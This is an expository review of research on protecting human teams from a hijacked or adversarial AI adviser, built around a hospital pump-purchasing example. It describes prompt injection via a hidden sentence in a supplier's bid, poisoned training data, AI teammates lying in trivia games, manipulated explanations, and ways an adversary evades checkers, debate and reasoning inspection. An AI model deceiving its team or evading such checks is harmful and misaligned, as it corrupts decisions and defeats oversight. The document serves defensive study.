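People drift toward advice once they have seen it, so Berger and colleagues propose hiding the AI's advice from the people who decide. In their "hybrid confirmation tree", one person and the AI answer independently. If they agree, their answer is the decision. If they disagree, a second person who has seen neither answer breaks the tie. Berger and colleagues tested this by recombining more than 41,000 recorded decisions from 10 datasets, on tasks that included diagnosing skin cancer and spotting faked videos. The method was 4.45 percentage points more accurate than giving people the AI's advice, and it needed a second person in 22 to 49 per cent of cases.

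For a team with an adversary, results when the AI is wrong matter more than the average, which mostly reflects cases where the AI was right (77 per cent in these datasets). When the AI was wrong, the tree did about 12 points worse than people who received the advice and 17 points worse than people with no AI. People who received wrong advice that contradicted their own answer kept their answer in 80 per cent of cases. The independent tie-breakers rejected the AI's wrong answer in only 47 per cent, apparently because cases that mislead the AI tend to mislead people as well. When the first person makes the same mistake as the AI, the case closes without further review.

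The tree did 10.4 points better than ordinary advice when the AI was right and 11.9 points worse when the AI was wrong. If those gaps held for any AI, the tree would be better only when the AI was right more than about 53 per cent of the time. The trivia adversary was right far less often. This extrapolation is rough because an adversary chooses its errors, while the AIs tested with the tree made theirs by accident. Still, a procedure that improves decisions with an honest AI can make them worse with a hostile one, which is a risk for a team that doesn't know which kind it has.

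The tie-breakers' choices could also help detect an adversary, but only weakly. They sided with the AI in 71 per cent of disagreements when it was right and 53 per cent when it was wrong, or about 64 per cent overall. If an adversary was wrong in every disagreement, but only on cases as hard for people as the ones this AI got wrong, the tie-breakers would still side with it 53 per cent of the time. By a standard calculation, it takes roughly 200 disagreements to tell 53 from 64 per cent with a 5 per cent chance each of a false alarm and a miss. If the adversary lied on easier cases, the tie-breakers would presumably reject more of its answers and expose it sooner.

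### Checking a proposal against calculated values

The independent answer can also come from an AI instead of a person. In the board game Diplomacy, seven players each control a country. They negotiate in private, then reveal their moves at the same moment, so a player can promise support and attack instead. *Should I Trust You?* (Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) checked players' proposals with CICERO, an AI that Meta built to play the game. CICERO can estimate how well each country will do after any combination of moves, and these estimates do not depend on how persuasive a message is.

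The method translates a message into the moves it proposes and the moves it promises. It then calculates three values:

- Bait: how much the recipient would gain by accepting, if the sender keeps the promise.
- Switch: how much the recipient would lose by accepting, if the sender breaks it.
- Edge: how much the sender would gain if the recipient accepts and the sender breaks the promise.

Suppose Austria asks Italy for support. Italy expects 5 points from its own plan, 7 if it helps and Austria keeps its word, and 2 if it helps and Austria attacks. The bait is 2 (7 − 5) and the switch is 5 (7 − 2). If attacking would raise Austria's expected score from 4 to 7, the edge is 3. The offer is attractive to Italy but dangerous, because Austria would profit from breaking it. A small neural network uses the three values and the message's wording to classify whether the message should be flagged.

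Wongkamjan and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 messages from games between people, who had marked their own lies. It flagged 20 messages, and 19 of them were lies, but that was only 24 per cent of the 80 lies in the sample. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, which judged the messages directly with CICERO's predicted moves for the sender as a guide, caught 55 per cent of the lies but flagged nearly half of all messages. That model is small and old by current standards, so a newer one might do better.

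Of the 61 lies the method missed, 41 contained no proposal it could evaluate. A player can feign friendship or withhold information without proposing a move. In a second test, on games in which CICERO played, people checked the flagged messages against the moves that followed and judged 73 per cent of the flags correct. Wongkamjan and colleagues have not tested whether the method's warnings help players during a game.

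Edge is the most relevant of the three values to detecting an adversarial teammate because it concerns who benefits, which can help distinguish a hostile adviser from a faulty one. The pump team could independently calculate each supplier's total cost from the bids and the regulator's failure records, then check whether the adviser's departures from those figures always favour Supplier B. The team would have to do this by hand because no equivalent of CICERO exists for hospital purchasing. It would also have to think of Supplier B as a party with an interest, which is easier in a game where every player's interests are visible on the board.

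### When the team has no good answer of its own

All of these comparisons need independent answers that are better than chance. If people answer yes-or-no questions no better than a coin flip, they will disagree with every AI half the time, whether it is honest or hostile. One of the datasets that Berger and colleagues used comes close to this. People trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51 per cent of the time, against 87 per cent for the AI. In three of the versions in which the AI also gave an explanation or stated its accuracy, the confirmation tree did worse than just giving people the AI's advice. Teams often use an AI for tasks that people do this poorly, and on those tasks the disagreements that an answer-first procedure records are mostly due to chance.

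A person who doesn't know the answer should therefore be able to record that, but having an AI available discourages this. In the first study of *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people without AI declined to answer 36 per cent of the time, and the option to ask an AI nearly eliminated such responses. A team should collect first answers while the AI is unavailable, and accept "don't know" as an answer.

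People may also give a careless first answer just to get to the AI's advice. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes a study of 77 people who worked with a language model that gave them plausible misinformation. Those who relied on it most tended to skip understanding the task and to paste in whole paragraphs. A rule can make such people answer before they see the AI's advice, but a careless guess won't protect them or give the team a useful answer to compare with the AI's.

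Even good independent answers can show only that the AI adviser and the people disagree, not who is wrong, and the pump team may never find out. If all three team members prefer Supplier A and the adviser recommends Supplier B, the useful response is to ask which facts the recommendation depends on and check them, including the alarm record. If the members are divided, the adviser's support for one of them looks like ordinary help, so nothing prompts the team to check it. A split team therefore has more reason to verify the adviser's claims than a unanimous one.

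The last difficulty is that people who rely on an AI for years may lose the skill that makes their own answers worth recording. Berger and colleagues cite research in which people who navigate by GPS learn their surroundings more slowly and with more errors, and early education studies in which students learned less when they relied on AI too heavily. They also cite work that found benefits when people first tried to solve a problem themselves. Answering first might therefore help people keep their skill, but Berger and colleagues consider the long-term effects of AI use unclear, and their own data cover single decisions rather than years of work.

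## Does a second AI help to check the first?

When people can't judge an AI's advice well, a second AI might do it for them. It could be another adviser that answers the same question, a dissenter that argues against the option the team is leaning towards, or a moderator that decides how much weight each member's answer gets. Researchers have tested only moderators against the trivia adversary, and only in a replay of stored games. The evidence on advisers and dissenters comes from honest AIs and from AIs that researchers told to defend a wrong answer.

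### More advisers

A second opinion makes people follow an AI less often, but it doesn't clearly help them choose when to follow it. In *Does More Advice Help?*, Lu, Wang and Yin (2024) showed people film reviews along with an AI's verdict on whether each review was positive or negative. In the first of three preregistered experiments, with 428 people, some participants also saw another person's verdict. Those participants followed the AI less often both when it was wrong and when it was right, and their accuracy did not change significantly.

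In the second experiment, with 516 people, the researchers told some participants that the second opinion came from another AI, although it always came from a person. The label made no significant difference. Accuracy fell significantly in two of the four groups that saw second opinions.

In the first experiment, a dissenting opinion reduced people's reliance on the AI by a similar amount whether the AI was right or wrong. The published statistics for the second experiment imply that the AI was right about 15 of the 20 reviews, so people who relied on it less would tend to reject more good advice than bad. If the AI were wrong as often as the trivia adversary, the same drop in reliance would probably improve decisions. If an adversary were usually right, people would still lose more good advice than bad, as they would with an honest AI.

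In a third experiment, some of the 336 participants could request a second opinion. Those who did relied less on wrong advice without rejecting more good advice, but only when the second opinions usually agreed with the AI. Because they chose to ask, they may have differed from people who didn't. A pharmacist already convinced by a hijacked adviser would see little reason to ask for a second opinion.

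Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, tested larger panels. They asked 260 people to judge whether a person earned more than $50,000, would reoffend, or would want a second date. People answered first, then saw advice from one, three or five AIs and gave a final answer. Each AI was a decision tree, a simple program that predicts by following a series of rules, and a language model put the tree's reasons into words. Every tree was right in 35 of 50 cases.

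Three advisers led to better decisions than one on two of the three tasks. On the income task, for example, average accuracy was 73.7 per cent with three and 70.6 per cent with one. Five advisers were not significantly better than one on any task. But the effect of agreement among the advisers matters more for a team with an adversary. These are the results for panels of three:

| Task | Switched to the majority's answer: panel unanimous / split | Kept a correct answer against a wrong majority: panel unanimous / split |
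| --- | --- | --- |
| Income | 84% / 44% | 21% / 60% |
| Reoffending | 56% / 28% | 42% / 75% |
| Dating | 63% / 35% | 32% / 65% |

When one adviser disagreed with the other two, people were much more likely to keep a correct answer that the majority opposed. The difference may partly reflect the cases themselves, because the researchers did not choose which ones would split the panel. With panels of five, people switched answers less often on two tasks when one adviser dissented, but when the panel split three to two, they were no more accurate than before the advice.

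If a vendor hijacks one of the pump team's three advisers, the two honest ones can break the unanimity that makes people give up correct answers. If the vendor controls all three, the team would be better off with only one adviser. Tsuchiya and Baba warn that someone could copy AIs cheaply to create an "artificial majority". None of the advisers in their experiment was hostile, so it shows how people respond to agreement but not to a coordinated attack.

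### An AI that argues against the group

A devil's advocate challenges what a group is about to decide. An AI could do this without the career risk a person might face. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, tried this with 24 groups of four people in South Korea. Each group had three "seniors" and one "junior", who believed the seniors would decide the junior's bonus. The groups chose a new team leader and a contractor, and the instructions led the seniors to prefer a safe option and the junior a bold one.

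Every group made one decision without AI and one with it. In 12 groups, a language model posted a gentle counterargument or question in the chat after every eight messages. In the other 12, the junior could also send the model private messages, which the model rephrased and posted as its own.

The juniors were more satisfied with the outcome when the AI produced its own counterarguments. When it also passed on their views, their sense that they could safely disagree fell from 4.25 to 3.17 on a seven-point scale. Some juniors had hoped the AI would give their opinion more weight, but some seniors said they ignored it because it was an AI. Only 12 juniors used each version, so the size of these effects is uncertain.

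The final decisions matched the seniors' preference about 80 per cent of the time, and the AI did little to change them. Neither task had a correct answer, so Lee and colleagues could not test whether dissent improved the decisions. Their dissenter also opposed whatever the majority believed. In the pump team, such a dissenter might argue for Supplier B if the pharmacist, nurse and finance officer had already rejected it. A dissenter that always challenged the AI adviser's recommendation would suit this team better.

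*LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026) provides evidence on accuracy. In this experiment, 138 groups of three tried to choose the best of several job candidates. Each person had some facts that the others lacked, so a group had to share them to identify the right candidate. In some groups, a language model without access to the right answer summarised the discussion, encouraged quiet members to speak and played devil's advocate. Of these groups, 56.5 per cent agreed on the best candidate, compared with 32.6 per cent of groups without the model.

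The experiment can't show how much of the gain came from the dissent, because the model also summarised and encouraged people. Encouragement alone could still matter in the pump case. If the nurse has seen Supplier B's alarms fail at another hospital, asking her could bring out a fact that the hijacked adviser has left out. But the groups in the experiment had no AI adviser to contradict, and the facilitator could also be hijacked and leave the nurse's answer out of its summary.

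### Debate between two AIs

In a debate, two AIs defend opposite answers and a person decides between them. Researchers usually compare this with "consultancy", in which a single AI argues for an answer that may be wrong. A consultant arguing for a wrong answer resembles an adversarial adviser, except that the person usually knows its answer may be wrong.

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), the debaters and consultants could quote from a story that the judges could not read in full. When people played these roles, judges were right 84 per cent of the time after a debate and 74 per cent after a consultancy. Dishonest human consultants deceived the judges in 40 per cent of cases. When AIs played them, debate had no advantage (78 per cent, against 80 for consultancy), partly because AIs at the time were bad at arguing for a wrong answer.

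Debate's advantage over consultancy appeared with better AI debaters. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), human judges chose the wrong answer in 12 per cent of debates and 22 per cent of consultancies. Consultants with the wrong answer often quoted passages that seemed to support it and left out the ones that disproved it. In a debate, the opponent can quote the missing passages, but only if it finds them. Most of the judges' errors in debates happened because the debater with the right answer argued badly, mainly by choosing poor quotations.

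Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, used a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, and did not give the debaters a hidden text. Participants chose between two statements about a little-known scientific or technological development, read a debate or questioned a consultant, and then chose again. About half began with a mistaken general belief about the topic.

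Debate raised accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent, a statistically significant gain. With a consultant, accuracy fell from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent. However, the groups started at different levels and finished only nine points apart. The percentages are consistent with groups of about 92 and 80 people, so chance could easily produce a gap that large. The gain within the debate group is better evidence for debate, but even after it, the judges were only slightly more accurate than a coin flip.

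Several judges did better than one. When Carro and colleagues combined the judges' separate answers into a vote weighted by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8 per cent before the debate to 65.3 per cent after it. Discussion among human judges after the debate did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0 per cent before the discussion and 62.2 per cent after it. The pump team could therefore have an AI argue for Supplier A against the adviser's case for Supplier B, and its members could vote separately before discussing the choice.

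Debate between two AIs might protect the team's choice of supplier without revealing whether the adviser has been hijacked. One side has to defend the worse supplier even when both AIs are honest, so a bad argument for Supplier B is not evidence of hijacking. The protection also depends on what the debaters know. If both rely on a file that leaves out the alarm failures, neither will tell the team about them.

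### An AI that assigns the weights

The monitors from the trivia study only classified the AI's behaviour, and they tended to classify it as benign. A moderator has more power because the weights it assigns determine the decision. The four language models had this role in the replayed trivia games, where they divided the influence points. Musaffar and colleagues withheld the questions from them because the answers might have been in their training data.

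Three of the four scored slightly below the human teams over the full games, and all four lost a significant number of points to the attack. The replay is a fair test of the original attack because the adversary chose its lies using the record of who had been right and did not respond to the influence points. It does not test an adversary that adapts to a moderator.

Performance fell most for the two models built to reason at length, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. Musaffar and colleagues suggest that a small error early in a chain of reasoning may grow as the model builds on it. But both models had performed best before the attack, which alone could explain their larger losses.

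In a simple calculation based on the game's error rates, each player is right 42 per cent of the time. The AI is right 75 per cent of the time when honest and 31 per cent under attack. One moderator gives all the points to the most accurate member and notices the attack at once. Another always gives everyone equal weight.

| Moderator | Average score with the honest AI | Average score under attack | Fall |
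| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trusts only the most accurate member | 2.25 | 1.26 | 44% |
| Gives everyone equal weight | 1.51 | 1.18 | 22% |

The moderator that relies on the most accurate member loses twice as large a share of its score, but it scores higher both before and during the attack. Scores under attack are a better guide for choosing a moderator than the share lost, because a moderator that never made good use of the honest AI will lose little of its score.

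Moderators may also follow a misleading majority. *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (Ko, Shin and colleagues, 2026) studied teams made up only of AIs. One language model made the final decision after reading the answers and reasons of five others, some of which had secret instructions to defend a wrong answer. Most models coped with one or two misleading peers, but their accuracy fell sharply when there were three. When all five were misleading, Gemma3 12B was right less than 10 per cent of the time.

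Accuracy fell on most tasks when a single misleading peer wrote three paragraphs instead of one sentence. More capable peers also lowered accuracy more. On several tasks, peers built on a Qwen model misled another Qwen model more than peers built on GPT-4o did, which may mean that a model is more easily swayed by arguments from its own model family.

Ko and colleagues mostly used small or older models, but they found a similar weakness in a model built for reasoning. None of their teams included people. The AI adviser in the pump team is one of four members, so it can't form a majority alone. But if it persuades the nurse and the finance officer, a moderator that reads the chat will find three members in favour of Supplier B and one against.

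### Why the second AI must be independent

A second AI can expose the first only if the two don't fail together. Suppose that an adviser and a checker answer the same yes-or-no questions, and that each is right 75 per cent of the time when honest. Their rate of disagreement depends on whether they share errors or a hijacker:

| Adviser | Checker | How often they disagree |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Honest | Honest, with unrelated errors | 37.5% |
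| Honest | Honest, with the same errors | 0% |
| Always lies | Honest, with unrelated errors | 75% |
| Always lies | Hijacked in the same way | 0% |

The attack doubles how often the adviser and an independent checker disagree. But a checker that makes the same errors as the adviser, or has been hijacked by the same attacker, always agrees with it, so the team learns nothing from comparing the two. Complete agreement over many decisions is therefore a reason to doubt that the checker is independent.

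Even with an independent checker, an adversary that lies only occasionally is hard to detect from the number of disagreements. If the adviser lies in one decision out of ten and is otherwise honest, the disagreement rate rises only from 37.5 to about 41 per cent. The team would do better to examine what each disagreement is about, at least when the decision is important.

Measured rates of shared errors are high. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of questions. The majority vote discarded correct minority answers, but a team could treat disagreement as a reason to look up the law. With 15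 models, though, at least one will often disagree with a correct answer too.

A checker from another company may still make the same errors as the AI it checks. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared many pairs of models on questions that both got wrong. Two related Llama models gave the same wrong answer 97 per cent of the time. A Google model and one from the company Writer did so 99.9 per cent of the time, although neither company had publicly described a link between the models. More accurate models also tended to share more of their errors, so choosing a more accurate checker may make the check less independent.

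*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 difficult science questions. All four models got six of the questions wrong. They often gave their shared wrong answers with high confidence, so a team could not have relied on low confidence to spot these errors. The sample is small and the analysis exploratory, so the study is weak evidence about how common such errors are.

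Using different models seems to help when AIs discuss a question. Carro and colleagues formed panels of AI judges and gave some of them a false belief about the topic. When every judge ran on the same model, those in the minority abandoned a correct answer more often than a wrong one. In mixed-model panels of seven, minority judges abandoned a correct answer 11.1 per cent of the time and a wrong one 27.8 per cent of the time. Discussion raised the accuracy of these mixed panels from 58.3 to 64.3 per cent. The judges also had different personas, which may explain part of the benefit.

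All these figures concern honest mistakes. None measures how often one attack compromises two AIs, but the ways a teammate can become adversarial suggest that this could happen easily. A sentence hidden in Supplier B's bid reaches every AI that reads the bid. Poisoned web pages can enter the training text of several developers' models. Two assistants with different names may run on the same model or take instructions from the same vendor.

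Shared errors also help an adversary choose its lies. It could test a false claim on several popular models beforehand and use the claim only if they accept it. A checker would then confirm the lie without having been hijacked. The checker still limits the attack, because the adversary has to give up lies that other models would contradict.

The pump team can make the checker more independent by changing what it reads as well as who built it. The checker should answer before it sees the group's chat or the adviser's recommendation, for the same reason that people should record their own answers first. It should take data on alarm failures from the regulator's records, not from the bids. A hijacked adviser could still exaggerate the value of Supplier B's warranty, but if it claimed that no alarm failures were on record, the checker could use the regulator's records to contradict it.

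## Does transparency about the AI's part reveal a hidden aim?

A team can demand openness from the adviser or its supplier instead of checking the adviser from outside. People use the word "transparency" for at least four such demands. An adviser that Supplier B has hijacked could meet each of them and still hide its aim.

| Demand | What the pump team learns | What a hijacked adviser can still hide |
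| --- | --- | --- |
| Say that a member is an AI | The adviser in the chat is software | Its aim, and who is steering it |
| Mark the AI's contributions | Which messages and edits came from the adviser | What it left out, and its influence on what colleagues write |
| State whom it serves | The adviser works for the hospital, or for a vendor | Instructions that its provider conceals or doesn't know about |
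| Show its reasons | Why it recommends Supplier B | The real reason, if it can offer a plausible substitute |

The trivia AI already met the first two demands. The players knew that it was an AI and which answers were its own, but they still lost points because of its lies.

### Can people recognise an AI without being told?

An AI teammate needs a label only if people can't spot it by themselves, and in the experiment reported in *The Social Blindspot in Human-AI Collaboration*, they mostly couldn't. The researchers analysed data from 905 people in 572 groups of three. Some groups were all human, and the rest had one or two AI members. Everyone appeared in the chat as Kevin, Stuart or Bob. The AI members wrote casually, made occasional small mistakes and were told never to reveal that they were AI. They checked the chat about every 25 seconds and posted a message half the time, so their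 timing seemed natural.

Each group had one of three tasks: ranking salvaged items by usefulness after a crash in the freezing wilderness, deciding whose life a self-driving car should put first, or inventing a film plot. People did the task alone, discussed it for ten minutes and then did it alone again. A supportive AI encouraged the others and looked for agreement, while a contrarian one questioned assumptions and disagreed. Neither kind had a hidden aim to steer the group towards.

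Afterwards, people judged whether each teammate was human or AI, or chose "not sure". They correctly identified human teammates in 55.8 per cent of judgements and AI teammates in 30.8 per cent (their sensitivity as a monitor). But they also called human teammates AI in 27.6 per cent of judgements (their false positive rate), so they were barely better than guessing at detecting AI. If half of all teammates were AI, a verdict of "AI" would be right about 53 per cent of the time.

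Nobody had warned the participants that a teammate might be an AI, so these figures don't show how well people do when they are looking for one, for example by asking test questions. The closing question may also have led some participants to suspect an AI, which would have raised the number of "AI" verdicts.

The AI's manner affected the groups whether or not people recognised it. When two people worked with one contrarian AI, they reported psychological safety (the sense that a person can speak up or make a mistake without being punished) 0.67 standard deviations lower than people in all-human groups. Raters who didn't know which groups included an AI scored these groups' discussions 0.86 standard deviations lower. A supportive AI raised the discussion score by 0.59 standard deviations and did not significantly change psychological safety. The statistical models let the effect differ by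 task, and the paper doesn't make clear whether these estimates are averages across the three tasks or describe only one.

However, on the survival task, people who had worked with one other person and a contrarian AI improved their own rankings more than people in all-human groups did. People grouped with two supportive AIs also improved more than those in all-human groups. An unpleasant AI teammate may therefore be useful, and a team that treated its own discomfort as a warning sign could remove a good critic. An adversary would have good reason to adopt a supportive manner instead.

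The paper argues that disclosure alone is not enough, because the effects remained after the researchers allowed for how well each person had identified the AI. The experiment didn't test disclosure, since no group learned about the AI until the end, so this is a reasonable guess rather than a finding. Suspecting an AI privately is different from having a label that the whole group can see and discuss.

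### Does a label weaken the AI's influence?

Two large experiments found that an AI label made almost no difference to how much a message persuaded people, though both tested individuals and not teams. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans a message that a language model had written in favour of a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The label named an expert AI model as the author for some participants and a human policy expert for others, and the rest saw no label.

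The messages raised support for the policies by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. The difference between the AI label and no label was 0.11 points, with a margin of error of just under two points. Support rose about one point less among people who saw the AI label than among those who saw the human label, but this difference was not significant. The AI label called the model an "expert", and a plainer label might have prompted more doubt.

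Earlier findings were mixed. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, describes an experiment in which people judged arguments less persuasive when they were labelled as coming from an AI. In another, people rated the source of advice as less competent when they knew it was an AI, but were just as willing to use the advice. People can therefore think less of a source without being less influenced by it, and a team that wants to limit an adversary's influence should care more about how the source affects people than about their opinion of it.

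*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) tested labels in live conversation. In July 2026, 1,500 adults in the United Kingdom each discussed one of 60 policy issues with a chatbot that argued for a set position. Their views moved 12.6 points towards that position on a 100-point scale without a label, and 13.1 points with a label before the chat and a banner throughout it. The researchers had decided in advance to treat any effect of labelling smaller than 3.7 points as negligible, and their test ruled out a larger one. People had noticed the label, since 97.8 per cent of them remembered it.

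Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest that people learned nothing new from the label. In every group, including the one without a label, 98 to 99 per cent said they had talked to an AI. This can't explain the American result, because only 31 per cent of the people in that study who saw no author thought an AI had written the message. The label therefore gave many readers new information, but it still made no difference. Another explanation, from Gallegos and colleagues, is that a factual, logical argument may be convincing whoever wrote it.

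A label might have more effect in a team that believes all its members are human. If two of the three members in a chat favour Supplier B, the third may go along with them, but might not after learning that one of them is an AI. Neither experiment tested this, because each participant dealt with the AI or its message alone.

### What does a label cost an honest AI?

Labels would be a poor safeguard if they made people stop working with honest AI teammates. In experiments with pairs, people have often cooperated less with an AI than with another person, which researchers call the "machine penalty". *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation* (Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut, 2026) tested for this penalty in groups made up of three people and a simple program that the researchers labelled as either a human or an AI.

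The groups played ten rounds of a public goods game. In each round, each of the four players received 100 tokens and chose how many to put into a shared pot. The pot then grew by half and the players split it equally. Each token in the pot therefore returned 0.375 tokens to the player who gave it, while the group gained half a token. A selfish player would give nothing, even though the group does best when everyone gives everything.

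Among the 236 participants in the final sample, the AI label changed the average contribution by less than five tokens in either direction. The researchers chose that limit after registering their plan, so the test is somewhat weaker than a preregistered one. The label also had no detectable effect on how people played a later one-to-one game or on what they considered an acceptable contribution. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, too, the label alone didn't make people feel colder towards the chatbot or rate it as more manipulative.

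But the players in the public goods game saw only the group's total. Mutzner and colleagues think this may be why the label didn't matter, since nobody could connect the labelled player with anything it did. Suppose the three people each give 100 tokens and the AI gives nothing. The pot grows from 300 to 450, and each player gets 112.5 tokens back. The AI has kept its 100, so it ends the round with 212.5. Each person can work out that the other three gave a total of 200, but not whether one of them gave nothing or all three gave about 67.

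In about a third of the groups, the programmed player gave nothing in every round. People's contributions there differed little from those in groups with a generous program. Labeling the AI does little harm under these conditions, but it also gives the group no way to identify a freeloader. If the group could see who gave what, it could identify the freeloader, but the machine penalty might return and affect honest AIs too. Mutzner and colleagues propose testing whether it does.

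### What can a record of contributions show?

Software marks an AI's contributions by labeling every message, edit and recommendation with its author as it enters the team's record. A useful audit also needs the time, the model version, the instructions it was running under, the documents it opened and the person who accepted each suggestion. The AI must not be able to change any of this information afterwards.

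If the hospital buys Supplier B's pumps and their alarms start to fail a year later, an investigator can trace the purchase back to the message in which somebody first claimed that no failures were on record. If the adviser wrote that message, the investigator can check the record for which files it had opened by then. An adviser that never saw the regulator's data may have lacked information. One that opened the data and then denied that any failures existed has misread or misrepresented the data, and its other recommendations deserve a closer look. If the claim came from a hidden sentence in Supplier B's bid, the hospital can also find every other decision in which an AI read that bid.

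Researchers can count the AI's errors in the stored trivia games only because each answer is attributed to a specific team member. A record of only the team's scores would show that something had gone wrong but not who was responsible. The experiment did not compare teams with and without this attribution, so it can't show whether marking contributions helps people catch an adversary while the team is working.

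An adversary can keep its influence out of its own entries in the team's record by working through other people. If the adviser persuades the nurse in a private chat and she then argues for Supplier B in her own words, the record attributes the argument to her. The same misattribution happens without an adversary when people paste an AI's paragraphs into their own messages. To show the AI's part, the record would have to include private conversations with the adviser, which staff may reasonably resist.

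Omissions are even harder to attribute to a hidden aim. The record can show that the adviser opened a document about alarm failures and never mentioned it, but every adviser leaves out most of what it reads. The pharmacist reading the record before the purchase would have no reason to pick out this omission, though an investigator who already knows that the alarms failed would see its importance immediately.

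### Does it help to state whom the AI serves?

People in a third group of the British chatbot experiment saw the same AI label and were also told which position the chatbot would argue for, how it would try to persuade them and that it had been instructed to hide its goal. They moved 6.3 points towards the chatbot's position, about half as far as people in the other two groups. The chatbot was identical in all three groups and had no information about which disclosure a person had seen.

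People in this group were more aware that someone had tried to persuade them, by 0.71 points on a seven-point scale. They also argued back more and rated the conversation as more manipulative. They didn't become noticeably angrier or leave early. After the two compulsory exchanges, they wrote slightly more than people who saw no disclosure.

Naming the sponsor probably didn't make the difference. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr told everybody that the conversation was outreach from "a campaign promoting this policy", so even people who saw no label had some idea whose side the chatbot was on, and they still moved 12.6 points. Similarly, a "Sponsored" label did not significantly reduce an assistant's influence in the shopping experiment. For the pump team, "Supplier B provides this assistant" may therefore reduce the assistant's influence much less than "This assistant has instructions to recommend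 Supplier B and not to tell you". Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment can't show which part of the fuller disclosure mattered, because people saw all of it at once.

The fuller disclosure also made people find the campaign's methods less acceptable and support stronger penalties against it. They may have been reacting mainly to the instruction to conceal the goal, in which case disclosure would do less damage to an honest adviser's reputation. The experiment did not include an honest adviser, so it did not measure this effect.

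It also measured influence, not accuracy. The chatbot argued about policies, which have no answer key, and half the shift in opinion disappeared whether its arguments were good or bad. The pump team wants to be more selective, discounting the adviser's claims about Supplier B without ignoring its sound advice about maintenance contracts.

The bigger difficulty is that the disclosure was true, because the researchers had written the chatbot's instructions and could quote them. Someone who secretly sets up an assistant to favour Supplier B will not disclose that. And when an outsider has hijacked the adviser through a sentence in a bid or a planted memory, its provider may sincerely state that it serves the hospital. That false assurance might make the team less careful than no assurance at all.

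Rauchfleisch and Jungherr acknowledge that such statements depend on what the operator reports, and argue that disclosures should be binding and open to audit. A hospital could require both in its contract and compare the declared instructions with those the adviser runs under. This comparison would expose a few lines added by a dishonest supplier or insider, but not a preference that came from poisoned training data, because no instruction contains that preference. A binding statement would at least make concealment by a provider a breach of contract that the hospital could prove later.

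### Can its reasons be trusted?

The team could ask the adviser to explain why it prefers Supplier B. An explanation gives people something to check, but it also gives an adversary another way to influence them. *When AI Persuades* found that people trusted misleading explanations nearly as much as honest ones. An older experiment shows that someone can steer people by changing only the explanations, not the recommendations.

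Li and Yin (2024), in *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, gave people four tasks: judging whether a person earned more than $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend, whether a text was biased, and whether a text was toxic. For each case, an AI gave a recommendation and a score for every feature it had used, such as education or working hours. A positive score meant the feature counted in favour of one answer, and a negative score meant it counted against that answer.

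The researchers collected decisions from 272 people and used them to train a small neural network to predict how a person would decide, given the case, the recommendation and the explanation. It was 65 to 79 per cent accurate, depending on the task. They then searched for explanations that would make the network predict the decision they wanted. They required each altered explanation to support the AI's recommendation overall, so that it would not openly contradict the advice. The method did not need access to the AI that made the recommendations.

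An invented example shows how much that rule allows. The AI predicts that a woman earns more than $50,000, and someone wants people to reject the prediction.

| Feature | Original score | Altered score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Education | +0.4 | +0.1 |
| Working hours | +0.3 | −0.4 |
| Age | −0.1 | +0.4 |
| Total | +0.6 | +0.1 |

Both totals are positive, so both explanations support the prediction. But the altered one presents her working hours as counting strongly against the prediction and her age as providing most of the support for it.

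In the main test, Li and Yin tried to make people's decisions less fair. On the income task, for example, they pushed people towards high estimates for men and low ones for women. Compared with explanations from two standard methods, the altered explanations made decisions significantly less fair on three of the four tasks, though on only one of the two measures of fairness each time. On the toxicity task, the effect was marginal.

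People who received the altered explanations did not rate them as significantly less transparent, useful or understandable than other people rated the standard ones, and they trusted the AI about as much. These ratings are indirect evidence that people missed the manipulation, because nobody saw both versions of an explanation. When the researchers used the same method to help people, accuracy improved on three of the four tasks. The ratings again barely changed, so people could infer little about an explanation's purpose from their impression of it.

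An attack of this kind would get past several of the safeguards discussed so far. The AI's recommendations stay as accurate as before, so neither a monitor that counts its errors nor a second AI that compares only answers would detect the attack. The experiment involved one person at a time and numerical scores, whereas the pump team's adviser would explain itself in prose. Prose leaves even more room for choosing what to emphasise, but it is unclear whether the same method would work with prose explanations.

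An AI can also explain its own abilities. Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Predictions*, found that people matched their trust to the AI's reliability better when it told them about its strengths and weaknesses. The AI in that study was honest, but a hijacked adviser could admit to being unsure about delivery dates and claim to be strong on safety records, and the admission would make the claim more believable.

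Many LLMs also write out their reasoning before they answer, and a team could ask to read it. If the hijacked adviser's reasoning mentioned the sentence hidden in Supplier B's bid, the team would catch the hijacking. But unlike the adviser in the DISARM experiment, an adversary doesn't have to state its aim there.

The same model writes both the reasoning and the answer, so the reasoning may be no more candid. An operator can also edit it or show only a summary, and a preference from poisoned training data might shape the answer without appearing in the reasoning. A suspicious passage is worth investigating, but finding none doesn't show that the adviser is safe. Suppose, for illustration, that one adviser in ten is hijacked and that the written reasoning would reveal this in 40 per cent of those cases. Finding nothing suspicious would then lower the chance that the adviser is hijacked only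 from 10 per cent to about 6.

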